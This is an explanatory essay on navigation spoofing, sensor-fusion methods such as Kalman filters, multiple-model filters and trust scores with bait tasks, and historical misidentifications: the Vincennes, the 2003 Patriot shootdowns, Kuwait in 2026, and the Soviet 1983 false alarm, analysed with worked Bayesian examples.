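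Crews in the Strait of Hormuz have sometimes had to steer by eye since at least June 2025. The problem grew much worse after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* reports that roughly 1,100 ships were affected, some of which appeared to be at airports or over a nuclear power plant. According to DefenseMirror's *Ship Clusters Appear near Strait of Hormuz*, one tanker reported a speed of 102.2 knots, when about 16 is typical.

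Other false tracks were harder to spot. On 10 March, ships off the United Arab Emirates appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the strait. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that MarineTraffic identified the tracks as false partly because they did not match the ships' reported headings.

Humphreys told Scientific American he was "quite certain" that Iran was doing the spoofing. An expert quoted by Lloyd's List agreed that Iran was trying to deny use of the strait, but added that neighbouring countries had turned on their own defences against drones. Some of the interference may therefore be a side effect of those defences rather than an attempt to mislead ships.

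By August, interference was below its March peak and less of a concern than physical attacks, according to the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, a British centre that collects reports from merchant ships. In November, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026) reported that interference had increased again in the Arabian Gulf. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reported that jamming was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day around the strait and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

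Invented ships also returned that month. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) describes a supertanker called the *Khat Shekan*, or "Line Breaker", that seemed to sail past an American blockade on 23 November. It had no International Maritime Organization number, the permanent identifier assigned to every such ship, and no recorded voyages before the previous day. Analysts concluded that the position was very likely fake and that the ship might not exist. Some thought Iran might be sending a message, but nobody has shown who created the track.

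Recent evidence from the Baltic and Black Seas mostly shows general interference, which may be jamming rather than spoofing. BlackSeaNews' *Від Балтійського до Чорного моря* (From the Baltic to the Black Sea) describes a map of 3 November 2026 with disruption along almost all of NATO's eastern flank. Strong interference around Stockholm followed on 21 and 22 November. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports that a Finnair flight approaching Kuopio in Finland had to climb away and try again after GPS interference. One analyst blamed the Stockholm jamming on a ship in the Baltic with its tracker off, and a Danish naval officer suspected Russia. InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (Large-scale GPS failures recorded in the Baltic region, 2026) reports that Sweden's transport agency saw no sign of a natural cause but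 declined to accuse another state without specific evidence.

### Predict, compare, correct

Tracking software often relies on the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. The filter estimates an object's position and velocity, along with the uncertainty in each, and updates these estimates with every reading.

In a hypothetical example, an aircraft flies in a straight line at 200 metres per second and reports its position every two seconds. The tracking filter's last estimate put it 5,000 metres along the line.

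1. Predict: the aircraft should cover 400 metres in two seconds, so the filter expects it at 5,400 metres. The standard deviation of this prediction, its typical error, is 50 metres.
2. Compare: the new reading is 5,460 metres, a gap of 60 metres.
3. Correct: the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. The fraction is called the gain.

gain = prediction variance ÷ (prediction variance + reading variance)

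A variance is the square of a standard deviation. If the readings also have a standard deviation of 50 metres, the gain is 2,500/5,000, or one half, and the new estimate is 5,430 metres. A less accurate sensor would result in a smaller gain. The filter also uses the gap to adjust its estimate of velocity.

Before the correction, the software checks whether the gap between the prediction and the reading is plausible. Their combined error has a standard deviation of √5,000, or about 71 metres. A common rule is to reject readings more than three standard deviations from the prediction, here about 212 metres. This limit is called a gate. A sudden jump of 1 kilometre is about 14 standard deviations, so the filter ignores it.

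Suppose the reported position drifts 20 metres further from the true one with each update. The table leaves out ordinary noise and, at first, any correction to the velocity.

| Update | Error in the reported position | Gap between prediction and reading | Error in the filter's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | 20 m | 10 m |
| 2 | 40 m | 30 m | 25 m |
| 5 | 100 m | 39 m | 81 m |
| 10 | 200 m | 40 m | 180 m |
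| 50 | 1,000 m | 40 m | 980 m |

The gap levels off at 40 metres because the filter moves halfway towards each false reading and starts its next prediction from there. After 100 seconds the estimate is almost a kilometre off, and the gate has rejected no readings.

Software could still detect that the gaps between predicted and reported positions are all in the same direction, since gaps from genuine readings should average about zero. But a filter that also corrects its velocity estimate will gradually treat the extra 20 metres every two seconds as real movement at 10 metres per second. Its predictions will then match the false readings, and the gaps will shrink towards zero.

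The position error caused by a wrong velocity grows with the length of the forecast. After five minutes, a velocity error of 10 metres per second adds 3,000 metres to any error in the starting position. If the error is sideways, an aircraft that will pass 4 kilometres from a ship may appear to be on course to pass within 1 kilometre. The aircraft then looks much more threatening on closest point of approach, one of the cues in the navy algorithm. An error in the other direction could make an attacker look harmless.

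### Objects that turn

A simple Kalman filter assumes steady motion, so its predictions become less accurate when a pilot turns. An aircraft turning at three times the acceleration of gravity departs from a straight line by about 60 metres in two seconds and 240 metres in four. If the gate (the area around the predicted position within which the software accepts readings) is too narrow, the software may reject correct readings during an important manoeuvre.

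A multiple-model filter runs several filters side by side, perhaps one for straight flight and another for a turn. Suppose it gives straight flight a probability of 90 per cent and a turn 10 per cent. The next reading is exactly where the turning filter predicted and 150 metres from where the straight-flight filter predicted. If prediction errors have a standard deviation of 71 metres, that reading is about 9.5 times as probable if the aircraft is turning as if it is flying straight. Bayes' rule raises the probability of a turn from 10 to about 51 per cent, and the combined estimate shifts towards the turning filter's estimate.

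Adding motion models helps the system follow real manoeuvres, but it also makes more false ones believable. For example, if a designer adds a model for very sharp turns, the system may also accept a forged track that makes such turns.

Developers can also train a neural network to predict movement. They give it the first part of each recorded track, compare its prediction with what happened next, and adjust the network to reduce the error. With enough ship tracks, it can learn where tankers usually turn and which ports they visit. Over several hours, this can make its predictions much more accurate than a straight-line forecast, which might cross land at the first bend in a channel.

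The accuracy of the network's predictions depends on ships moving as they did in its training data. In the week to 7 August 2026, UKMTO's AIS data showed 18 ships leaving through the Strait of Hormuz. Twelve took a northern route, six took a southern route and none used the normal traffic lanes. A predictor trained on peacetime traffic would probably have placed them in the normal lanes, even if no positions had been spoofed.

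Forged tracks can also get into the training data. Bergman found that whoever faked the warship tracks had mostly put them where real warships would use AIS. A network trained to flag unusual movement might well have classified them as normal.

### When movement itself suggests a threat

On land, software may use movement to decide what deserves an officer's attention. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for protecting a military camp. The paper comes from the German sensor company Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB.

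The design has two security perimeters around the camp and a camera sensor that detects movement over a wide area. In the example, the sensor picks up a fast-moving vehicle and a group of people inside the outer perimeter. The software roughly classifies them and uses the motion imagery to analyze the threat. An officer can open an explanation of the result, watch close-up video from steerable cameras and read recommended countermeasures. Anneken and colleagues want a human to remain the "final and sole decision-maker".

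This system is a proposal illustrated with schematic screens, so it gives little idea of how often such ratings would be right. As at sea, movement leaves intent uncertain, because a vehicle speeding towards the gate could be bringing in a casualty. The close-up cameras are a sensible addition because their evidence does not depend on speed, though they would help less if a deceiver had also disguised the vehicle.

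### Checking a position against another sensor

Radar can test a self-reported position because it measures distance and direction independently. In the drift example, the aircraft's reported position would differ by 1,000 metres after 100 seconds from the position measured by a radar accurate to 100 metres. The comparison would reveal little in the first few updates, when the drift is smaller than the radar's error.

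Coverage is a more serious limit. A ship's radar cannot see a surface vessel far beyond the horizon, and satellites may not pass overhead at the right time. One suspect track showed the destroyer USS *Roosevelt* four nautical miles inside Russian waters near Kaliningrad, but it was so short that Bergman had no image to compare with it. If a GPS error gives a ship the wrong position for itself, software that plots its radar contacts on a chart will misplace them too. Humphreys therefore mentions radar "decoupled from GPS" as a fallback. Physical decoys can also defeat the comparison by giving the radar something real to detect.

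Sources that agree may also have drawn their data from the same place. The false track of the *Ross* appeared on both MarineTraffic and VesselFinder, which might look like independent confirmation. In the *Defender* case, TWZ reports that a receiving station near Odesa supplied the false positions to MarineTraffic and that the same data went to other tracking sites.

Records can expose an invented ship, as they did with the *Khat Shekan*, but they are less useful against a stolen identity. Tankers carrying Iranian oil have used the identities of scrapped ships, and anyone can look up the AIS numbers of many warships online.

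Humphreys has suggested adding a digital signature to each AIS message so that receivers can verify who sent it. This would make it much harder to invent a track for someone else's ship. But it would require replacing up to hundreds of thousands of radios, and it would not help when a ship's own GPS receiver is wrong, because the ship would then sign a false position.

Another approach is to navigate by signals other than GPS. Zak Kassas and his laboratory at Ohio State University tested this in a US Defense Department exercise in the Mojave Desert. According to Scientific American, they used mobile-phone towers to navigate a ground vehicle for nearly five kilometres during deliberate GPS jamming, with an error of only a couple of metres. However, the test involved jamming rather than spoofing, and there are few phone towers in mid-ocean. Kassas also works with signals from Starlink and weather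 satellites, which might be usable there.

### Trust scores and planted tasks

When several sensors disagree, software can give more weight to those that have been reliable. But reliability is hard to measure without already knowing the right answer. Many systems measure it by how well a sensor agrees with the others, which works only while most of them are accurate.

Suppose five sensors measure the distance to a ship that is 10 kilometres away, and an enemy makes some of them report 13. If the enemy controls two, the average is 11.2 kilometres, but the median, or middle value, is still 10. If the enemy controls three, the median becomes 13. Scoring each sensor's reliability by its agreement with the others would then make the problem worse over time, because the two accurate sensors would keep losing trust when their readings differed from the majority.

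Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, tried to get around this with planted tasks whose answers are already known. DASH stands for Deception-Augmented Shared Mental Model and has no connection with the US Air Force trials of the same name. The researchers simulated a surveillance team made up of ground robots with cameras, an image-recognition model, a human analyst and a command centre. Each member has a trust score:

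trust = (tasks that matched the consensus + 10) ÷ (all tasks + 10) × e^(−0.001t)

The last term slowly reduces trust as time t passes. When a score falls below 0.3, the command centre issues a "bait task" that looks like ordinary work. A robot might be asked to photograph an object that the command centre has planted, or an analyst might receive an image that someone has already verified. A correct answer restores the score to 1. If the answer is wrong, the command centre reinstalls the robot's software, retrains the model or replaces the analyst.

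Wan and colleagues compared the full system with three simpler versions, running 100 simulations of each. In the standard setting, an attack had a 30 per cent chance of succeeding against a robot, 10 per cent against the model and 5 per cent against the analyst. They then raised these chances to 60, 40 and 20 per cent, with attacks at a moderate rate.

| Version | Approximate mission success in the most vulnerable setting |
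|---|---|
| Information sharing, trust scores and bait tasks | Over 80% |
| Information sharing and trust scores | 60% |
| Trust scores only | 20% |
| No defence | 10% |

The first two rows suggest that the bait tasks added about 20 percentage points. Information sharing seems to have added even more. The full system cost about 50 per cent more to run in this setting, largely because of the bait tasks and repairs.

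The results are less clear in the other main test, which kept the standard chances and raised the attack rate to its maximum. The paper gives the full system's success rate as about 80 per cent in the abstract, 70 per cent in the results and 60 per cent in the conclusion. The undefended version succeeded around 10 per cent of the time or less, so the full system's advantage is large on any of these figures, but its exact size is uncertain.

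The simulation was also much simpler than a battlefield. The researchers trained the model to recognise cars, trucks, humans, animals and trees on CIFAR-10, a public set of tiny photographs with no category for humans or trees.

In the most vulnerable setting, attackers controlled about 65 per cent of the robots even with the full system in place. The command centre relied on the model and the analyst to confirm what the robots had found. Attackers controlled the model only about 10 per cent of the time and the analyst less than 2 per cent, which is probably why most missions still succeeded. The experiment suggests that a team that loses most of its sensors may still succeed if the people and software checking the reports are not compromised.

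The trust formula is slow to react. Without the decay over time, a new robot would have to disagree with the consensus 24 times in a row before its score fell below 0.3, and a robot with 100 good tasks behind it would have to disagree 257 times. An enemy who takes over a trusted robot could do a lot of damage before the first bait task. But the decay ensures that every robot eventually faces a test, since even a perfect score drops below 0.3 after about 1,200 units of time.

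Bait tasks don't depend on a majority vote, so they can expose a false consensus that trust scores would reward. But they only work if the command centre is secure, which Wan and colleagues assume, and if the enemy cannot tell bait from real tasks. A compromised robot that recognised the bait could answer it correctly, regain full trust and go back to sending false reports.

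## Two mistaken shootdowns, 1988 and 2003

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after the crew misread correct data from the ship's computers. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft after the software misidentified them as missiles and the crews accepted the classification. Enemy deception played no part in any of these shootdowns.

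### A real threat rated harmless

The opposite mistake, not firing on a real threat, preceded both shootdowns. On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, and 37 sailors died. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, write that the ship's commander chose not to engage the approaching aircraft because he did not believe it was a threat. He knew the aircraft was there but misjudged its intent.

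The United States then revised its rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a ship may fire. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) records that, under the revised rules, captains did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them before firing. The change in effect lowered the firing threshold, which meant more false alarms.

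American commanders in the Gulf also had a standing instruction to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the area, so most of the aircraft given this label were probably harmless. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, set out to correct the instruction only after the *Vincennes* had fired.

### Seven minutes on the *Vincennes*

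On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, about 27 minutes late. Airliners and military aircraft shared the airfield. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. His team had the cruiser's data tapes, which recorded what its Aegis system detected and, for most operators, which buttons they pressed. The table compares the tapes with what the crew reported at the time or remembered later. Times are GMT and distances are in nautical miles.

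| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet, sending civil code 6760 | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only code 6760 | The supervisor announces a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its commander that it will fire on an F-14 at 20 miles; one officer says "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft |
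| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | Some of the crew later remember a descent starting at about 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | An operator begins calling out range and altitude whenever the internal voice circuit is free |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | The captain, told that the aircraft is descending and speeding up, turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet, when the missiles hit | The ship later reports 7,800 feet and descending |

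All of the roughly 290 people on board died. The airliner had climbed steadily inside its assigned air corridor from take-off until the missiles hit.

The F-14 report came from misused equipment. Aegis queried aircraft automatically and matched each reply to a track. The identification supervisor also had a separate panel that displayed replies from a "range gate", a range of distances he set himself. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. As its symbol moved towards the ship, the gate stayed over the airfield, so the panel continued to display replies from there.

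Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the reply. An atmospheric effect called ducting could have carried its signal to the ship. The reply was code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode, and intelligence reports linked that code with Iranian F-14s. It appeared on the panel once or perhaps twice, and the main system never attached it to the airliner. Another operator, the tactical information coordinator, challenged the aircraft again and received only a civil reply, but he still became convinced that it was an F-14.

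The airliner's track number also changed. Ships in the area shared tracks over a data link. The *Vincennes* first reported the airliner as 4474, but the frigate USS *Sides* reported it as 4131, and that became its number. At 06:51 the British warship HMS *Manchester* used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have read the wrong aircraft's data.

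The tapes show that someone selected track 4474 for five seconds at 06:52. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the crew later reported for the airliner, whose actual speed was about 385. But it was at 11,900 feet, so it can't explain the reported altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty found that the link never assigned track number 4131 to two aircraft and ruled out a mix-up of this kind. The change of track number may have added to the confusion, but it is not an official cause of the altitude error.

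### The descent that never happened

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the misread altitude the most puzzling mistake. Most of the mistaken reports came from the tactical information coordinator, whose console correctly showed the altitude rising. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator may have called out only the range, which was falling, and that listeners took it for altitude. The coordinator may also have mixed up the two numbers on his screen.

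A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist proposed "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation. They suggested that the coordinator was so sure an F-14 was attacking that he unconsciously misinterpreted later readings to fit that belief. Crews in the threat-rating studies similarly kept to a template when the data conflicted with it. The explanation is plausible, but the specialists reached it after the event and had no way to test it.

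The layout of the displays made the error harder to catch. The large screens in front of the captain could not display altitude. Each console had a small readout of the current altitude, but an operator had to remember earlier readings to know whether an aircraft was climbing. The captain's main air-defence adviser had a readout directly in front of him but did not check it before passing on the report. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment to the floor.

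Three other crew members backed up the report of a descent, though Crowe was not sure they had reached that view independently. If they were repeating what they had heard, their reports added little to the first. One man remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's altitude as it fell, about half a minute after the missiles struck.

The ship's own radio warnings to the aircraft gave its correct altitudes: 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. On the *Sides*, about 18 miles away, operators watched the aircraft climb, and some of them judged that it was an airliner carrying pilgrims. They said they told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it.

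The airliner's crew never answered the warnings. The pilot was probably too busy with two air traffic control centres to listen to the civil emergency frequency. Fogarty also found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling, so the pilot might not have known they were meant for him even if he had been listening.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still closing on a ship in the middle of a battle. The timeline partly supports both views. Before anyone is known to have reported a descent, the captain had already announced that he would fire, which is consistent with Crowe's view. But he then held his fire at 20 miles, partly because the aircraft was not emitting fighter radar signals,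 and fired only after hearing that it was descending. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had used only the data from his ship's system.

The error then spread beyond the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with Crowe's first public account, which described the aircraft as diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor.

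The American military was investigating itself, without the flight recorder or wreckage from Iran. Fogarty and Crowe held Iran partly responsible because it had let an airliner fly over a battle, although Fogarty recorded that the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. The finding that the airliner was climbing is more reliable than these judgements about blame, because it contradicted the *Vincennes* crew's account and matched observations from the *Sides*.

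No Iranian tried to deceive the ship, but fear of deception made the evidence in the airliner's favour count for less. Crowe argued that an attacker could easily send a civil code and would probably prefer to fly in an air corridor if that confused his target. Both points are reasonable, but as with the faked transponder reply, a cue that every attacker is expected to fake can't show that an aircraft is harmless. Distance and height are then among the few reassuring cues left, and an airliner that has just taken off towards the ship is both close and low. Fogarty therefore recommended that flights climb to at least 25,000 feet before crossing the Gulf.

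### What the navy built afterwards

The navy's TADMUS programme, which later led to the threat-rating algorithm, tried to make this kind of misreading less likely. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes a six-part prototype screen for a ship's captain and tactical action officer.

Three of the parts support a quick decision about one aircraft. The first lists the aircraft's current data with clear labels. The second plots its speed, altitude, course and range over time, together with the distance at which it could release a weapon. A captain could see at once from this plot whether an aircraft was climbing. The third shows each planned response, such as a warning, as a bar running from the earliest to the latest point at which it would be useful.

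The other three parts help the officers slow down and compare. One lists the evidence for and against the current assessment, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept that assessment. Another marks whether each reading fits typical threats and non-threats. The last ranks all the tracks that need attention.

The designers chose these parts partly because of errors in earlier experiments. Under pressure, officers most often left something out, whether by failing to take a defensive measure, missing a step in the rules of engagement or overlooking an important aircraft. The researchers deliberately made their scenarios ambiguous to resemble coastal waters. Hutchins and colleagues explain that crews generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 as more of a threat, but many ordinary flights are in between. Iran Air 655 was in that middle band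 when the captain fired.

Hutchins and colleagues report that the prototype significantly improved experienced officers' decisions. Officers also liked being able to read a radar's identity directly, without interrupting another operator to ask. These results suggest the prototype might help prevent errors like those on the *Vincennes*, where correct numbers were hard to take in. But the prototype received its data directly from a scenario generator instead of the ship's sensors, so the results are weak evidence about what officers would do with a faulty sensor or a wrong classification.

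### Aircraft classified as missiles

In the 2003 war, the main task of Patriot missile crews was to shoot down Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

Late on 22 March, Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was returning to its base in Kuwait as the second of a pair. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains what followed. The aircraft had just begun its descent from about 18,000 feet when a Patriot battery's software matched its flight path to the programmed criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated such a missile coming straight at them. The system's IFF query received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Both men in the Tornado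 died instantly.

The criteria were broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. An article for the Australian Army site The Cove lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the features the software analysed. A jet descending towards an airfield near a radar can briefly resemble a missile on all of these. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

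IFF should have prevented the shot, because a valid encrypted reply in Mode 4 would have stopped the software from classifying the Tornado as a missile. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the board concluded that the Tornado's was not, most likely because of a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. Ground staff had checked the Tornado's equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. Procedures existed for returning without IFF, but a crew unaware of the fault had no reason to use them.

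All coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore lacked the wider picture of the air traffic. The board thought this picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

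The second shootdown killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot. According to The Register (2004), he was returning to the aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. This time, the aircraft was classified as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed both cases and a third in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one. It cautioned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes.

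The Board was much firmer about IFF, finding that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. It was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. It also found that air-defence systems shared far less information than people tended to assume, so a battery could be "very much alone".

### Too many friends in the sky

The Board contrasted Patriot's nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles with about 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Eight of the nine engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. But Patriot also engaged two friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five of these eleven targets was friendly.

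Bayes' rule helps to explain why broad criteria and unreliable IFF were a bad combination. Suppose the odds that an unknown object is a missile start at 1 to 4,000. A missile never answers an IFF query. If friendly aircraft fail to answer 1 per cent of the time, silence is 100 times as likely from a missile, and the odds become 1 to 40. The flight path would then have to be 40 times as common among missiles as among silent friendly aircraft to make a missile as likely as not. If friendly aircraft fail to answer 10 per cent of the time, it would have to be 400 times as common. These failure rates are invented, and the starting odds would be different near a battery under attack. Broad criteria make such ratios harder to reach because more friendly flight paths meet them.

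The crews had little reason to make this kind of allowance. The Ministry of Defence describes them as fully trained, but to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised against general threats and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board likewise found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust its software. This design made sense for a heavy missile attack, when a crew would have no time to question each target, but it was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

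The crew that shot down the Tornado had very little evidence to weigh against the machine's output, so automation bias is an inadequate explanation. Their screen showed a missile, the IFF query went unanswered and they had no wider picture to consult. They also followed their rules of engagement. Much of the fault lies with the people who set the criteria, wrote the training and sent the battery into action before its communications equipment had arrived.

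The Board recommended more operator involvement, with changes to the software, displays and training. The *Vincennes* is a reason to be careful with this advice, because people were fully in control there and made the error themselves. The Patriot crew might have spared the Tornado if it had relied less on its computers, but the captain of the *Vincennes* might have spared Iran Air 655 by trusting his more.

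Requiring the crew and the software to agree before firing would not be enough. It could have worked on the *Vincennes*, where the tapes recorded the aircraft climbing while the crew reported it descending. But the crew that shot down the Tornado would have agreed with the software, because almost everything they knew came from it. An operator's approval is a useful check only when the operator has a separate source of information and enough time to use it.

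The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a controller after take-off, which could have revealed the Tornado's fault hours before it was shot down. He also wanted the cockpit warning to work for every kind of IFF failure. The Board suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft, though an enemy who learned of a corridor could use it too.

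### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

Another such mistake happened in Kuwait in March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. The official account is *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), from CENTCOM, the US command for the region. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters while Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members ejected and survived, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. CENTCOM said on 2 March that it was investigating the cause.

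According to TWZ, the Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles and hit all three aircraft. The Journal cited three unnamed people familiar with early accounts. TWZ could not confirm the report but thought it would fit the damage to one of the jets and the survival of everyone on board, because missiles fired by fighters usually carry smaller warheads than those fired from the ground.

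On 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) still described a Kuwaiti Patriot battery as generally suspected to be responsible. The headline claims more than the evidence supports, since the article allows that the cause might have been software, human error or both. The article also notes that in December 2024 an American warship shot down a US Navy Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile.

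The two explanations for Kuwait suggest different failures. If a Patriot battery fired, investigators would first check the classification criteria, the IFF codes and the battery's links to other units, all of which failed in 2003. If a fighter pilot fired, they would need to know what he saw, what his controllers had told him and whether he queried the F-15Es before each shot. In either case, a broken transponder on one aircraft would not be enough to explain the loss of three.

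## The Soviet alarms of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker south of Moscow indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and within minutes they indicated four more. Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a screen showing an attack and little time to decide. He correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. In the same years the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, ran a computer model to warn of a surprise American attack. Its officers abroad added to Moscow's fears by sending alarming reports that many of the officers did not believe.

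### How Oko detected launches

The alarm came from Oko ("eye"), a satellite system that had begun combat duty the year before. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the Soviet Union wanted it to gain warning time. Radars around the edge of the country could detect a warhead only after it rose above the horizon, which left Soviet leaders about 15 minutes to decide. Satellites could detect the launch itself and give them perhaps 30.

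Each satellite had an infrared sensor that detected the heat of a missile's exhaust. Sunlight reflected from clouds can look similar, so the designers chose a viewing angle that would suppress it. At the high point of its orbit, over northern Europe, a satellite viewed the American missile fields almost edge-on. A rising missile then stood out against black space, and a long stretch of air absorbed much of the sunlight reflected from below. The satellite could not detect a missile during roughly the first minute of flight, while the missile was still in the lower atmosphere.

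Forden and colleagues calculated that, on the night of the alarm, a straight line from the observing satellite, Cosmos 1382, through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have reached the sun. High clouds over the base, above most of the air that absorbs sunlight, could have reflected sunlight straight into the sensor. The satellite's viewing angle normally suppressed reflected sunlight, but under these conditions it would have made the sunlight much brighter.

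The role of clouds in the false alarm is an educated guess. In a 2002 history of the warning system, Podvig attributes the alarm to software that could not cope with reflections from the sun. Hendrickx, in *EKS*, attributes it to a viewing angle that let the setting sun blind the satellites. None of these explanations involves an enemy, and the last two are compatible, since sunlight could have produced the false signal and the software could have failed to reject it.

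### Petrov's reasons for doubt

In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". His instructions were to rely on the computer, but he gave several reasons for doubting it.

Petrov thought that the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. This was a good reason to doubt the alarm, because a warning of only a few launches is much more likely in a false alarm than in an all-out attack. But it depended on a guess about American plans, and an enemy who knew of this reasoning could exploit it by launching only a few missiles at first.

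Petrov was also suspicious because the alert was so clear. It had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he was not sure a real target could have done so in those conditions. If the checks all used the same satellite data, passing them was much weaker evidence of an attack than passing 28 or 29 independent checks would have been.

The third reason was a lack of confirmation. Operators watching for missiles told Petrov they saw none. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), ground radar had not confirmed a launch either, and Petrov trusted radar more than the satellites. At first, though, the lack of a radar detection meant very little. An American review of the period estimates that satellites gave about 30 minutes' warning of a land-based missile and radar about 13, so radar would not have detected a real missile until about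 17 minutes after the satellite alarm. Petrov said he felt relief after 23 minutes, by which time the lack of a detection was strong evidence against a launch.

He was never certain, and put the odds at 50-50. He later received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook.

The BBC says Soviet protocol called for nuclear retaliation, so Petrov's decision may have saved the world. Podvig's *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022) disputes this. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three levels of command above Petrov would have assessed it. Podvig argues that Soviet forces planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. On a warning alone, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command to prepare the forces. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, told the Associated Press that leaders would have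 waited for radar confirmation. The two men differ on what would have triggered a launch, but both think a satellite alarm would not have been enough. Podvig still praises Petrov, who could not know what would happen if he confirmed the attack.

### How much one alarm proves

Bayes' rule shows why a single alarm is weak evidence of something as rare as a nuclear attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is then 0.99/0.001, or 990.

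odds of attack after one alarm = 1/99,999 × 990, or about 1 to 101

The probability of an attack, given an alarm, is therefore about 1 per cent. Over 100,000 days, or about 270 years, the sensor would give roughly 100 false alarms and one real warning.

If a second sensor with the same error rates also reports an attack, and the two sensors make their errors independently, the odds rise by another factor of 990, to about 9.8 to 1, or a probability of about 91 per cent. If the second sensor should be able to see an attack but detects nothing, the probability falls to about 1 in 10,000.

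But if whatever fools the first sensor always fools the second, the second alarm adds no information and the probability stays near 1 per cent. The table shows the cases in between.

| First sensor's false alarms with a cause that also fools the second | Probability of attack when both sensors report one |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 20 | 16% |
| All | 1% |

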